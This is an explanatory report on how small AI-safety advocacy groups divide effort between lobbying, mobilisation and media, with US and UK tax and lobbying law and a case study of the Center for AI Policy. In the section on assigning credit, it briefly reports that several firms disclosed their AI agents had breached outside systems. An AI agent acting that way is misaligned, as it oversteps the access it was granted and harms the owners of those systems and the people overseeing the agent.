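# How small advocacy groups divide their effort between lobbying, public mobilisation and media to shape AI legislation

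## The three channels and the stages of a bill

Some small nonprofit groups are trying to persuade legislatures to pass laws on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. They work mainly in Washington, US state capitals and London, often with a handful of staff. They are concerned with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and above all with superintelligence, AI that would far exceed humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The companies building these systems also lobby, with far more money, so a small group has to decide where its limited staff time and money will have the most effect. It can try to influence lawmakers through three channels: direct lobbying, public mobilisation and media work.

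In direct lobbying, a group's own staff, sometimes with help from a hired firm, communicate with lawmakers or their aides to influence legislation. The AI Policy Network, a US nonprofit, lobbies in a conventional way. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June, a quarterly disclosure required by federal law, lists seven lobbyists, two of them former congressmen and the other five former congressional aides. They contacted both chambers about more than twenty bills and about "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence".

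Public mobilisation means getting citizens to act, whether by contacting lawmakers, protesting or joining a movement. PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, organises street protests, but they are often very small. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's US branch, has said this is because people who truly understand the issue tend not to like protesting.

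Media work includes coverage a group gets without paying for it (earned media) and advertising or sponsored content (paid media). ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prevent human extinction from AI, has worked with the educational video channel SciShow and other online creators on material about superintelligence.

One action can use two channels. When the activist Michael Trazzi went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices, he was both protesting and seeking attention that a one-day demonstration had failed to get. Campaigners often divide their work more broadly into an inside strategy (influencing officials through private access) and an outside strategy (influencing them through public pressure). Direct lobbying belongs to the inside strategy and mobilisation to the outside. Media work can belong to either, since an article in a newsletter read by forty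 congressional aides is aimed at insiders, while a television advertisement is aimed at the public. According to Transformer, people worried about AI safety have historically worked mostly on the inside, in government, think tanks and AI companies, and began turning to protest only a few years ago.

### What the groups ask for

Some groups demand much more than others. The more modest demands are for transparency, such as reporting serious incidents or protecting employees who disclose dangers. The AI Policy Network lobbied on an AI Incident Reporting Act and an AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It also lobbied for funding and a basis in law for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, which it also lobbied on, goes further and would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced systems. PauseAI wants a temporary halt to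 development, and ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence.

The size of a policy request affects how many people have to agree to it. A reporting duty costs a company little and can be one clause of a larger bill, so a committee chair and a few aides may be able to settle it among themselves, which suits direct lobbying. A ban would end the central plans of some of the world's most valuable companies, and no chair can slip it into a spending bill. Lawmakers who vote for it will want some sign that voters care. Mobilisation and media work are the channels that can raise the issue's salience, or how much it matters to voters compared with other issues.

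The fit is loose, though. ControlAI takes its very large demand to lawmakers in private briefings, which makes sense because a politician who has never heard the argument for a ban can't support one. One argument against taking any of it to the public comes from the writer Anton Leicht, cited by Transformer, who says a mass movement would end up promoting unworkable proposals and would tie serious organisations to protesters whom officials regard as cranks. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thinks many technical and policy people underrate the public's ability to follow a complex subject.

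### Who decides at each stage

A bill passes through roughly the same steps everywhere, but the people with the power to stop it differ.

| Stage | US Congress | US state | UK Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue noticed | Members and their aides | Legislators, governor's office | Ministers, civil servants, select committees |
| Sponsor found | Any member | Any legislator | Usually a minister |
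| Text drafted | Sponsor's aides and the chamber's lawyers | Sponsor's aides and the legislature's lawyers | Civil servants and government drafters |
| Committee | Committee chair | Committee chair, often a budget committee as well | A committee on which the government normally has a majority |
| Floor vote | House leaders; in the Senate, usually 60 of 100 senators | Leaders of each chamber | Government whips; the Lords can amend and delay |
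| Signature or veto | President | Governor | The monarch, as a formality |

Lobbying, public mobilisation and media can each bring AI risk to a legislator's attention, because aides take meetings, log calls from constituents and read the morning's press coverage.

Direct lobbying takes the least effort when a group is looking for a sponsor, at least in the United States. The group needs only one willing member of Congress out of 535, and willing members are not scarce. The current Congress has seen at least 99 bills related to AI, about half of them aimed at mitigating harms, according to an American Action Forum count cited in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an investigation by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO). Finding a sponsor is harder in Britain, where the government introduces nearly every bill that becomes law, so groups need to persuade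 a minister. A backbench MP can introduce a private member's bill, and twenty MPs a session win priority for theirs in a ballot, but such bills seldom pass if ministers object. Lobbying backbenchers is therefore mostly a way to put pressure on the government.

Direct lobbying is almost the only useful channel while a bill is being drafted. Mass phone calls cannot settle how a statute should define a frontier model, but an overworked aide may well welcome a page of suggested text from someone who knows the subject.

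Most bills in Congress do not get past committee, generally because the chair never schedules a vote. The chair answers to the voters of one district or state, so a national group's supporters have influence as constituents only if they live there. The others have to go through the chair's staff. State legislatures can be more open. Nebraska has a single chamber of 49 members and gives every bill a public hearing. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reported that two AI safety groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, hired lobbyists in Nebraska within days of each other, and that they combine lobbying with political donations and public campaigns in Republican-led states. In the House of Commons, the governing party usually holds most of the committee seats, so an amendment that ministers oppose nearly always fails.

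Once a bill reaches the floor, groups have far more legislators to persuade, and three or four staff cannot brief a majority of them in the weeks before a vote. Mobilisation and media work are most clearly useful at this stage. In the US Senate, most bills also need 60 votes to end debate, and the usual shortcut, a request for unanimous consent, fails if one senator objects. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Groups can avoid a separate vote by getting their text into a bill that Congress passes every year, above all the defence authorisation act. Senior members and their staff negotiate much of that bill in private, so groups must return to direct lobbying. In the House of Lords, expert argument will generally be more effective than large numbers of letters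 from voters, because peers have no constituents.

In the United States, the last decision on a bill rests with the president or a governor. California's legislature sends hundreds of bills to the governor at the end of its session, and in an election year the governor has until 30 September to sign or veto them. Lau and colleagues describe Gavin Newsom acting on many technology bills that month. Small groups rarely get meetings at this level, but Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, does. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June lists contacts with the White House and the Commerce and Treasury departments as well as Congress. The AI Policy Network, which also named seven in-house lobbyists, listed only the two chambers of Congress. Groups without such access have to rely on press coverage, public pressure, or allies the president or governor will listen to. Britain has no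 equivalent stage, as no monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708.

### The money on each side

Quarterly filings under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act make spending on federal lobbying measurable. Eleven of the largest technology, social media and AI companies, together with their main trade associations, spent $41.8 million from January to June 2026, up from $38 million a year earlier, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Six of those companies paid for 324 lobbyists between April and June.

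Lobbying spending has kept rising since. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any Big Tech firm, according to Gold (2026) in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

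The safety groups report spending far less than the companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI safeguards, spent $2.81 million between April 2024 and the start of 2026, or about $134,000 a month, according to Legis1, a site that tracks Congress and lobbying. The eleven companies and their associations averaged nearly $7 million a month, about fifty times as much. Legis1 found that the AI Policy Network spent $349,000 in the first three quarters of 2025, its first year of federal lobbying. Meta spends that much in under six days. Encode AI has reported $90,000 over three filings, according to congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation*.

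Adding outside firms' reports to an organisation's own may count the same dollars twice, because the organisation's report should already include what it pays those firms. This could inflate the AI Policy Network's $349,000, which combines $264,000 from its in-house filings with $85,000 from a hired firm. Double counting might also explain why POGO's growth rate implies about $6.1 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in the second quarter, while Issue One's figures for the three add up to $4.4 million.

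The industry totals do not measure opposition to AI safety law. Meta's spending covers everything it wants from Washington, including its fight over children's online safety. Broader counts of AI lobbying are even less specific. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, and Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found more than 3,500 people lobbying on AI that year, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Both counts include companies with quite different business before Congress, such as Shield AI, which lobbied on autonomous military technology and reported spending $1.4 million a year, according to Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*.

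The forms also don't record which side a lobbyist took. Anthropic and the AI Policy Network both listed the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, but the filings don't show whether they agreed. Opponents of regulation have more money, although some AI companies favour more oversight. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, overstated the imbalance when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The imbalance extends beyond lobbying. AI companies and their leaders gave over $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

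The filings also cover little of the other two channels. Federal law does not require a group to itemise what it spends on protests, videos or pitching stories to journalists. Britain's register of consultant lobbyists contains no spending totals.

### Outputs, outcomes and the problem of credit

A group can measure its results at three levels. Outputs are the things its staff do, such as holding meetings, generating emails and placing articles. Intermediate outcomes are things other people do that bring a law closer, such as a lawmaker signing a public statement, sponsoring a bill or calling a hearing. The last level is enacted law. A group has almost complete control over its outputs but hardly any over whether a law passes, so the easiest numbers to produce are the ones furthest from the goal. Even a policy that is adopted may not last. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which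 Transformer counts among the achievements of the inside strategy, needed no vote in Congress, and the Trump administration rescinded it.

Donors want to know a group's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the group's work. This is hard to measure when many groups and events could have influenced the same outcome. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 a researcher's resignation from Anthropic with a warning of existential risk went viral, the company's chief executive called for slower development, and several firms disclosed that their AI agents had breached outside systems. On 29 September, leading AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. Any group that had briefed officials or held a protest that month could claim that its work was decisive. Several such claims might be partly true,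 but the groups could still take far more credit in total than a single accord would justify.

Bills also rarely become law. In recent Congresses, only about 2% have done so on their own, although parts of others have passed inside larger bills. Suppose a group's support doubled a bill's chances, from 2% to 4%, which would be a large gain for the group. A researcher would need about 1,100 bills with the group's support and 1,100 without it, with support assigned at random, to detect that effect reliably by the usual statistical standards. The current Congress has about 99 AI bills, and groups choose to support the ones they think can pass.

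Most of the evidence comes from the groups themselves, who know their own work best and also need to use that work to raise money. Some of their claims are easy to check, because Congress publishes the names of a bill's sponsors and cosponsors, and anyone can read the signatures on a public statement. Claims about meetings are harder to check, because US lobbying reports list the chambers and agencies contacted but not the individual members.

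Groups can also underestimate their own influence. Insulate Britain, a climate group that blocked major roads to demand home insulation, declared that its direct action had not achieved its goals. Rogers told Transformer that Social Change Lab's research credits the same protests with greatly raising the profile of insulation, after which more moderate groups gained traction and policy changed. The protesters, the moderate groups and the officials who were already interested in insulation all have some claim to the result, but the order of events alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

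## Legal limits on what a group may spend on each channel

A US group's tax status limits how it can divide its money between the channels. Most groups choose between two forms of nonprofit. Donors to a 501(c)(3), the form that charities take, can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, but the charity can do only a limited amount of lobbying and can't support or oppose candidates. Donors to a 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, get no deduction, but the organisation can have lobbying as "its sole or primary activity", according to the IRS, the federal tax authority. It can also support candidates, as long as that is not its primary activity. The IRS has never officially defined "primary" (Aprill, 2019, *Examining the Landscape of 501(c)(4) Social Welfare Organizations*), so the exact limit on election work is unclear.

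### The two tests for charities

By default, a charity may devote "no substantial part" of its activities to trying to influence legislation. The law firm Venable's white paper *Lobbying* (2026) calls this test vague. The IRS has set no percentage and looks at all the circumstances, including how much money the charity spends on lobbying and how many hours staff and volunteers put in. Most tax practitioners think 3–5% of a charity's overall activities is safe, according to Alliance for Justice's *Public Charities Can Lobby* (2018). A charity that lobbies too much in a single year can lose its tax exemption and owe a tax of 5% of that year's lobbying spending. Managers who approved the spending knowing the charity would probably lose its exemption can owe another 5%.

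Congress created an alternative in 1976 because of concerns about this test, according to Tax Notes. A charity can make the 501(h) election by filing Form 5768 at any time during its tax year. Its limit then depends only on what it spends. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, the limit is 20% of the first $500,000 of "exempt purpose" spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million. Exempt-purpose spending covers most of a charity's budget, including lobbying and overheads, but excludes some fundraising costs. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a charity can spend at most a quarter of its limit on grassroots lobbying. In tax law, this means publicly taking a view on specific legislation and encouraging people to act on it, usually by contacting lawmakers.

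| Exempt-purpose spending in a year | Ceiling on all lobbying | Ceiling as a share of spending | Ceiling on grassroots lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% | $25,000 |
| $1 million | $175,000 | 17.5% | $43,750 |
| $1.5 million | $225,000 | 15% | $56,250 |
| $5 million | $400,000 | 8% | $100,000 |
| $17 million or more | $1 million | 5.9% or less | $250,000 |

A charity that spends $1 million can spend up to $175,000 of it on lobbying, made up of $100,000 for the first half of its budget and $75,000 for the second. It can spend the full $175,000 on direct lobbying, but no more than $43,750 on grassroots lobbying. If it spends that maximum on grassroots lobbying, it has $131,250 left for direct lobbying. The other $825,000 of its budget has to go on work that the law does not count as lobbying. Overheads count towards the limit as well as salaries, so one lobbyist who costs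 $150,000, including a share of the rent, would use up most of it.

The penalties are also milder than under the default test. A charity that exceeds its ceiling pays a 25% tax on the excess, so a $1 million charity that spent $200,000 on lobbying would owe $6,250. It loses its exemption only if its average spending over four years is more than 150% of either ceiling, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990)* (2025). For the same charity, those thresholds are $262,500 a year for all lobbying and $65,625 for grassroots lobbying.

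The election is especially useful to a group that relies on volunteers, because their unpaid hours no longer count toward the spending limit. If a charity trains volunteers to collect signatures door to door for a bill, it counts only what it spends on recruiting and training them and on printing the petitions.

### What counts as lobbying

The detailed definitions for charities that have made the election are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*. A message to a legislator or an aide is direct lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. The same goes for messages to other officials who help to shape legislation, if the main purpose is to influence it. A message to the public is grassroots lobbying only if it also encourages people to act. A charity does that if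 it:

- tells people to contact a legislator or an official involved in the legislation;
- gives a legislator's address, phone number or similar details;
- supplies a petition, postcard or something similar to send; or
- names a legislator who will vote on the bill as an opponent, as undecided, as the reader's own representative or as a member of the committee considering it.

A charity that has made the election can publish an article explaining the AI Risk Evaluation Act and recommending that Congress pass it without the article counting as lobbying. If the charity adds "Call your senator and ask for a yes vote", the article becomes grassroots lobbying, and its cost counts towards the $43,750. Naming a senator as undecided on the bill would generally have the same effect, even without asking anyone to call. In the regulation's examples, identifying an opponent as the "junior Senator from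 State Z" is enough, but complaining about "most of the Senators from the Farm Belt states" is not. If a charity has not made the election, the IRS generally regards advocating a bill's passage as lobbying even without a call to action.

Specific legislation includes proposals that no legislator has introduced yet, so a group can't avoid the limit by campaigning for its own draft bill. A slogan doesn't count as lobbying if people don't associate it with a particular bill. The regulation's example is a coupon for legislators printed with "I support a drug-free America". A postcard supporting "safe AI" probably wouldn't count either, unless it named a bill. A treaty that needs the Senate's consent counts as legislation once the president's representative begins negotiating it. On a ballot measure, the voters are the legislature, so advertising to them counts as direct lobbying, on which a group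 can spend its whole lobbying limit.

The spending ceiling doesn't apply to much of what AI safety groups do. They can discuss broad social problems with the public or with lawmakers, provided they don't address the merits of a specific proposal or urge people to contact legislators about one. A briefing on how superintelligence might cause human extinction is not lobbying unless the speaker recommends a bill. Trying to persuade a government agency to write a rule or a standard isn't lobbying either, because an agency is not a legislature. Technical advice is exempt if a committee or another legislative body has requested it in writing, but a request from one aide is not enough. Giving an aide a page of suggested text during drafting is therefore likely to be direct lobbying.

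Nonpartisan analysis is also exempt, even if it reaches a firm conclusion. A study can support a pending bill and name undecided senators, so long as it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to make up their own minds. It loses the exemption if it tells readers to write to those senators. A token presentation of the other side is not enough. In one of the regulation's examples, a charity fails the test because it broadcasts its own side of an argument at 8 p.m. on a Thursday and the other side at 7 a.m. on a Sunday.

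A group's research can also count as lobbying if the group later uses it to lobby. If it sends a report favouring a bill to 50 people, and two months later mails it to 10,000 with a letter urging them to write to their senators, it may have to count the cost of the report as well as the mailing. Only report costs paid in the six months before the mailing can count. If the group first distributes the report widely without the letter, for instance to universities and newspapers, it counts only the cost of the later mailing.

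Press coverage is relatively free of these limits. A charity's testimony against a bill counts as direct lobbying, not grassroots lobbying, even if journalists report it. In the two weeks before a chamber or full committee votes on a highly publicised bill, the IRS presumes that a paid mass-media advertisement is grassroots lobbying if it takes a view on the bill's subject and either mentions the bill or urges people to contact legislators. The rule covers television, radio, billboards and general newspapers and magazines, but its definition of mass media does not mention the internet. An advertisement that runs earlier counts only if it meets the ordinary definition of grassroots lobbying.

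These rules make mobilisation the hardest channel for a charity to fund near a vote, when constituents' calls are most clearly useful. The main exception is that asking a group's own members to contact legislators counts as direct lobbying, so the $1 million charity could spend up to $175,000 on it. Asking members to get other people to call is still grassroots lobbying. This gives a charity a reason to recruit real members as well as email subscribers.

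### Paired organisations and their donors

Many advocacy groups run both a 501(c)(3) charity and a 501(c)(4). In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983), cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld the lobbying limit on charities and noted that they could lobby through a 501(c)(4) affiliate. The two can share staff and an office, but they must keep separate accounts, and the 501(c)(4) must pay its share of the costs. Otherwise, deductible donations would subsidise unlimited lobbying. For the same reason, a charity may have to count a grant to its affiliate as its own lobbying.

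Suppose a group with $1 million puts $700,000 into a charity and $300,000 into a 501(c)(4). The charity can spend up to $130,000 on lobbying, of which up to $32,500 can be grassroots lobbying. The 501(c)(4) can spend its whole $300,000 on direct or grassroots lobbying. Together they can spend up to $430,000 on lobbying, including up to $332,500 on grassroots lobbying. A single charity with the full $1 million could spend up to $175,000, including up to $43,750 on grassroots lobbying. In practice the two organisations will have less than this to spend, because running two costs more than running one. It usually makes sense to do the research, public education and much of the direct lobbying through the charity and save the 501(c)(4)'s money for calls to action.

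Setting up two charities would not have the same effect, because the IRS combines their ceilings if one controls the other's decisions on legislation or their boards overlap enough. A group also cannot wait until it loses its charitable status for excessive lobbying, because it could not then become a 501(c)(4).

A 501(c)(4) has more trouble raising money than a charity because gifts to it aren't tax-deductible. For a donor who saves 35 cents in tax on each deductible dollar, a $100 gift costs $65 if it goes to a charity and $100 if it goes to a 501(c)(4). Private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, cannot make the 501(h) election and face separate taxes on lobbying. They can't earmark a grant for lobbying, but they can give a charity general support, some of which the charity can spend on lobbying. A group that depends on foundations will find research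 and public education easier to fund than a phone campaign for a bill, regardless of which would do more good.

### Registering as a lobbyist

The Lobbying Disclosure Act sets out which groups have to file quarterly reports, but doesn't limit their spending. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), employees are lobbyists if they contact officials more than once and spend at least 20% of their working time on lobbying, including preparation, over any three months. A group with at least one such employee has to register within 45 days if it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter, including payments to outside firms. Officials will next adjust the threshold for inflation in 2029, according to Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds* (2025).

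A very small group may never reach the registration threshold. For example, a group whose only lobbying expense is half the time of an employee who costs $120,000 a year would spend $15,000 a quarter on lobbying and would not have to register. Anyone who knowingly breaks the rules risks a fine of up to $200,000. If a foreign organisation largely finances or directs a group, as a London parent might with its US branch, the group has to name that organisation in its registration.

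The Lobbying Disclosure Act's definition of lobbying excludes grassroots and state lobbying, which is one reason federal filings show so little of what groups spend on mobilisation. Some organisations, including charities that have made the 501(h) election, may instead report their expenses under the tax definitions, which cover grassroots and state lobbying too, so two groups' reported totals may cover different kinds of work.

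### Charity and lobbying law in Britain

Charity law in England and Wales has no equivalent of the 501(h) scale. The regulator's guidance, *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities* (Charity Commission, 2022), distinguishes "campaigning", such as raising public awareness, from "political activity", which means trying to change the law or the policy of a public body. A charity can campaign as much as it likes in support of its purposes. It can also put all its resources into political activity for a while, but political activity can't be its sole and continuing activity or the reason it exists. Pressing a private company to change its behaviour is not political activity, so a charity could protest against an AI developer's plans without the protest falling under these limits.

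A group that exists to secure a particular law can't be a charity. The Charity Commission gives the example of an organisation seeking to end all animal experiments in the UK, which the courts refused to treat as charitable because only a change in the law could achieve its aim. A group founded solely to ban superintelligence would probably fail for the same reason. A charity that educates people about AI more broadly could still lobby for the ban as part of its work. In *Charities and campaigning* (2026), the Commission promised to stand by charities' right to campaign, but repeated that charities must never promote or criticise a party or candidate. They can, however, criticise a party's policies.

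The Lobbying Act 2014 created a register for consultant lobbyists. The Office of the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists' *Summary of investigation* explains that these are VAT-registered firms or individuals who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants for a paying client. A campaign group's own staff don't have to register, and neither does a consultant who contacts only backbench MPs. The registrar can impose fines of up to £7,500, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Lobbying review*.

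The Act also tightened the rules on what groups other than political parties can spend before elections. For a UK general election, the rules apply for the 365 days before polling day, according to Bond's *Campaigning under electoral law*. They cover public campaigning that people could reasonably regard as intended to influence how others vote. A group has to register with the Electoral Commission if it spends more than £10,000 on such work, including staff costs, according to OSCR's *When does electoral law apply to charities?* (2025). Bates Wells' *New spending limits for non-party campaigners* puts the upper limit across the UK at around £700,000. Private briefings don't count, and a campaign about AI is unlikely to count unless it favours particular parties or candidates or the issue becomes closely tied to one of them. If a snap election is called, the rules may cover money spent months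 before anyone knew an election was coming.

A group whose main aim is to change the law may set up as a non-charitable company limited by guarantee, a common form for nonprofits. It can then lobby as its only activity, but it gives up Gift Aid, which lets charities claim 25p from the government for every £1 a taxpayer donates. Some groups run a charity alongside the company, much like the American pairs. The Communications Act 2003 bans both from buying political advertising on television or radio, so any paid media campaign for an AI law has to run online, in print or on posters.

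## How existing groups spend their money and staff time

ControlAI had between 9 and 15 staff during 2025 and early 2026. About three of them, or between a fifth and a third, lobbied UK lawmakers. Few groups reveal even that much about how they divide their effort. Tax returns and lobbying filings don't split spending between lobbying, public mobilisation and media, and tax returns can appear almost a year after the year they cover. Appeals to donors give the most detail, but groups write them to raise money.

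| Group | Legal form | Size, with date | Main channel and likely division of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | UK-based nonprofit | 9–15 staff, 2025 to early 2026 | Direct lobbying and media; about 3 staff on UK lawmakers |
| PauseAI | Dutch foundation | Mostly volunteers, 2026 | Almost all mobilisation |
| PauseAI US | US nonprofit | At least 15 local groups, 2025 | Mostly mobilisation, some direct lobbying |
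| Encode AI | 501(c)(4) | $90,000 on federal lobbying over three filings, by 2026 | Mixed: federal and state lobbying, events, some mobilisation |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 501(c)(4) | Seeking donations, 2025 | Direct lobbying, mainly on the security of AI chips |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 501(c)(4) | $2.81 million on lobbying, April 2024 to the start of 2026 | Direct lobbying, backed by its own policy researchers |
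| AI Policy Network | US nonprofit | Up to $349,000 on federal lobbying, January to September 2025; 7 lobbyists, April to June 2026 | Direct lobbying, some media |
| Secure AI Project | US nonprofit | Raising money in 2025 for the next two years | Direct lobbying in state legislatures |
| Center for AI Policy | 501(c)(4) | $1.6 million a year and 10 staff, early 2025; now closed | Direct lobbying; 2 of 10 staff were lobbyists |
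| Future of Life Institute | 501(c)(3) with a 501(c)(4) | Gift worth about $665 million, 2021 | Grants to others, research, media and lobbying |

The last column is based on staff counts for ControlAI and the Center for AI Policy, and is inferred from activities for the other groups. Encode's filings average $30,000 a quarter, roughly the salary of one lobbyist paid $120,000 a year, but they don't cover its work on state bills. The AI Policy Network's 2025 spending would not have paid for seven full-time lobbyists, so either the group has grown or most of the seven lobby part-time. PauseAI US is best known for protests, but by 2025 it had also held more than 100 meetings with federal and state policymakers.

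The Future of Life Institute has far more money than the other groups. In 2021 it received a cryptocurrency gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, that would have funded the Center for AI Policy for about 400 years. The institute can afford to do lobbying, public mobilisation and media work at the same time, and it also funds smaller groups, including Encode.

Many of the smallest organisations concentrate on mobilisation. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) contains profiles of them collected in November. The groups wrote most of the profiles themselves, and nobody independently checked their claims. Vael Gates, who founded one such group, Humans in Control, and used to work full-time in grassroots advocacy, thinks grassroots and communications work are arguably the most underfunded parts of AI safety relative to their urgency and potential.

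### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) is unusually well documented for a small lobbying group because its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, published a detailed account of how it worked in May 2025, while trying to keep it open. CAIP began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. It averaged about six full-time staff and did not reach ten until January 2025.

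The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) eventually needed at least $1.6 million a year, or about $133,000 a month. Americans for Responsible Innovation was spending about the same amount each month on lobbying alone. Salaries and health insurance took up more than 90% of CAIP's budget, while events took about 3% and office space 2%. A group like this therefore divides its money between lobbying, public mobilisation and media largely by dividing its staff's time.

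CAIP's two lobbyists covered all 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. Its other staff included policy experts, press staff, and organisers who recruited volunteers and built relationships with trade associations and other interest groups. Green-Lowe argued that the lobbyists needed all of them, because congressional offices kept asking which part of the public CAIP represented and what other groups thought of its proposals, and CAIP lost credibility when nobody was working on the answers. He was arguing against cuts, so he had a reason to call every job essential. But if he was right, a group can't put its whole budget into the channel that looks most productive, because its lobbyists' success depends partly on its work in public mobilisation and media.

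CAIP wanted Congress to require private audits of the most advanced AI models, backed by a small government office that could block a model's release. It published a full model bill in April 2024 and a version designed to appeal more to Republicans a year later. Its staff had found that when they raised a ban on superintelligence, aides gave them blank stares and soon ended the meeting. ControlAI has since had more success asking for a ban in Britain. When a reader asked what would make Washington consider one, Green-Lowe guessed that it would take protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War, or a smaller movement if Britain, the EU and China had credibly agreed to join the ban.

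In just under two years, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices, hosted 20 events and was quoted or featured by news outlets 46 times. If its six staff cost as much per person as the later team, it spent about $4,500 per meeting. That overstates the cost of a meeting, because the same money also paid for research papers, a weekly newsletter and CAIP's other work.

Green-Lowe also wrote that CAIP met most of the aides responsible for AI policy about once a quarter. Its 406 meetings averaged roughly 53 a quarter, and reaching every office that often would have taken more than 500, so he must have meant a core group of perhaps 50 to 100 aides. Other aides have very little time for the subject. Green-Lowe estimated that the average aide can spend 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about AI, which a single CAIP meeting would have used up.

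CAIP reported some intermediate outcomes. It said three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, including one that protected the financial independence of safety officials. None of those bills passed, and outsiders can't check the claim because CAIP kept the offices' names private. Its public endorsements are easier to verify. It backed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It was the only organisation listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a bill to help laboratories that sell synthetic DNA check their customers. Several offices also invited it to suggest additions to the annual defence and spending bills, and it submitted fifteen.

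CAIP had barely started its mobilisation work when it closed. In February 2025 it brought teams from 14 universities to Congress to demonstrate AI risks to aides, and Representative Bill Foster spent half an hour at the event. CAIP expanded its network to 25 colleges and had planned to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington that autumn.

### Why it closed

CAIP raised money easily in 2024, when several donors gave six-figure sums after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that finding a new employee took 80 hours of work, while raising the money to pay that person for a year took one hour. He hired on that basis, but in 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half. Eight funders and individual donors turned it down, including Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI safety work.

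When Green-Lowe appealed to the public in May 2025, CAIP had about $150,000, enough to operate for little more than a month. One reader gave $10,000, which covered just over two days of costs. The group closed later that year.

The funders gave Green-Lowe no specific criticisms. Some told him they had better options, some said politics no longer looked like an effective route to AI safety, and others said third parties had advised against CAIP. A potential donor had little way of judging that advice. Funders often know things about a group that they won't say publicly, so a group that every large funder has rejected may have a serious problem that outsiders can't see.

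A former CAIP researcher later wrote that several people familiar with AI safety funding blamed the group's closure more on its own failings than on a general dislike of advocacy. CAIP had hired too quickly and put people in jobs that didn't suit them. It lacked technical expertise in places, and disagreements over its direction contributed to two early members leaving. The researcher came to give these mistakes more weight, but still thought funders demanded too much of advocacy groups. Nobody the researcher consulted thought CAIP had done more harm than good. CAIP's closure is weak evidence about whether lobbying works, because donors may have been rejecting this particular team.

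### Three researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe thought CAIP's troubles were part of a wider mistake in AI governance, a field he believed should have more advocates than researchers. In 2025 he counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working in the field in the United States, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

Using job titles from organisations' websites and LinkedIn, he put researchers, fellows and policy analysts in one group and government relations and communications staff in the other. He divided managers and support staff according to the work they supervised or supported. He left out technical safety researchers, most academics, government employees and CAIP's own ten staff.

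Some of these choices affect the ratio. Counting all ten CAIP staff as advocates would lower it to about 3.1, while adding 64 researchers at three British organisations whose work also applies to US policy would raise it to 4.8. When Green-Lowe assumed that every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and was half as effective at it as a professional advocate, the ratio stayed close to three.

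A bigger problem is that the count sorts people by job title. A policy analyst who drafts amendments for a Senate aide counts as a researcher, even though drafting is one of the most useful parts of direct lobbying. Green-Lowe kept his list private, offering it only to people with a specific question, so readers can't tell how many analysts do this work. The count is also more than a year old, and lobbying by safety groups has grown since.

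He argued that the ratio should be reversed because research on AI policy helps mainly by making advocates more effective. He compared researchers to surveyors and advocates to carpenters. One surveyor can help a thousand carpenters, but five surveyors and one carpenter will build very few houses.

Suppose a field's influence is A × f(R), where A is the number of advocates and f(R) is how much each achieves with the help of R researchers. Moving one person from research to advocacy adds one advocate's work but makes the other advocates slightly less effective. With about 56 advocates, the move is worthwhile unless that researcher was making every advocate at least 1/56, or 1.8%, more effective. One researcher is unlikely to add that much when more than 200 are already at work. Even if doubling the number of researchers doubled what each advocate achieved, the last researcher would add only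 about 0.5%.

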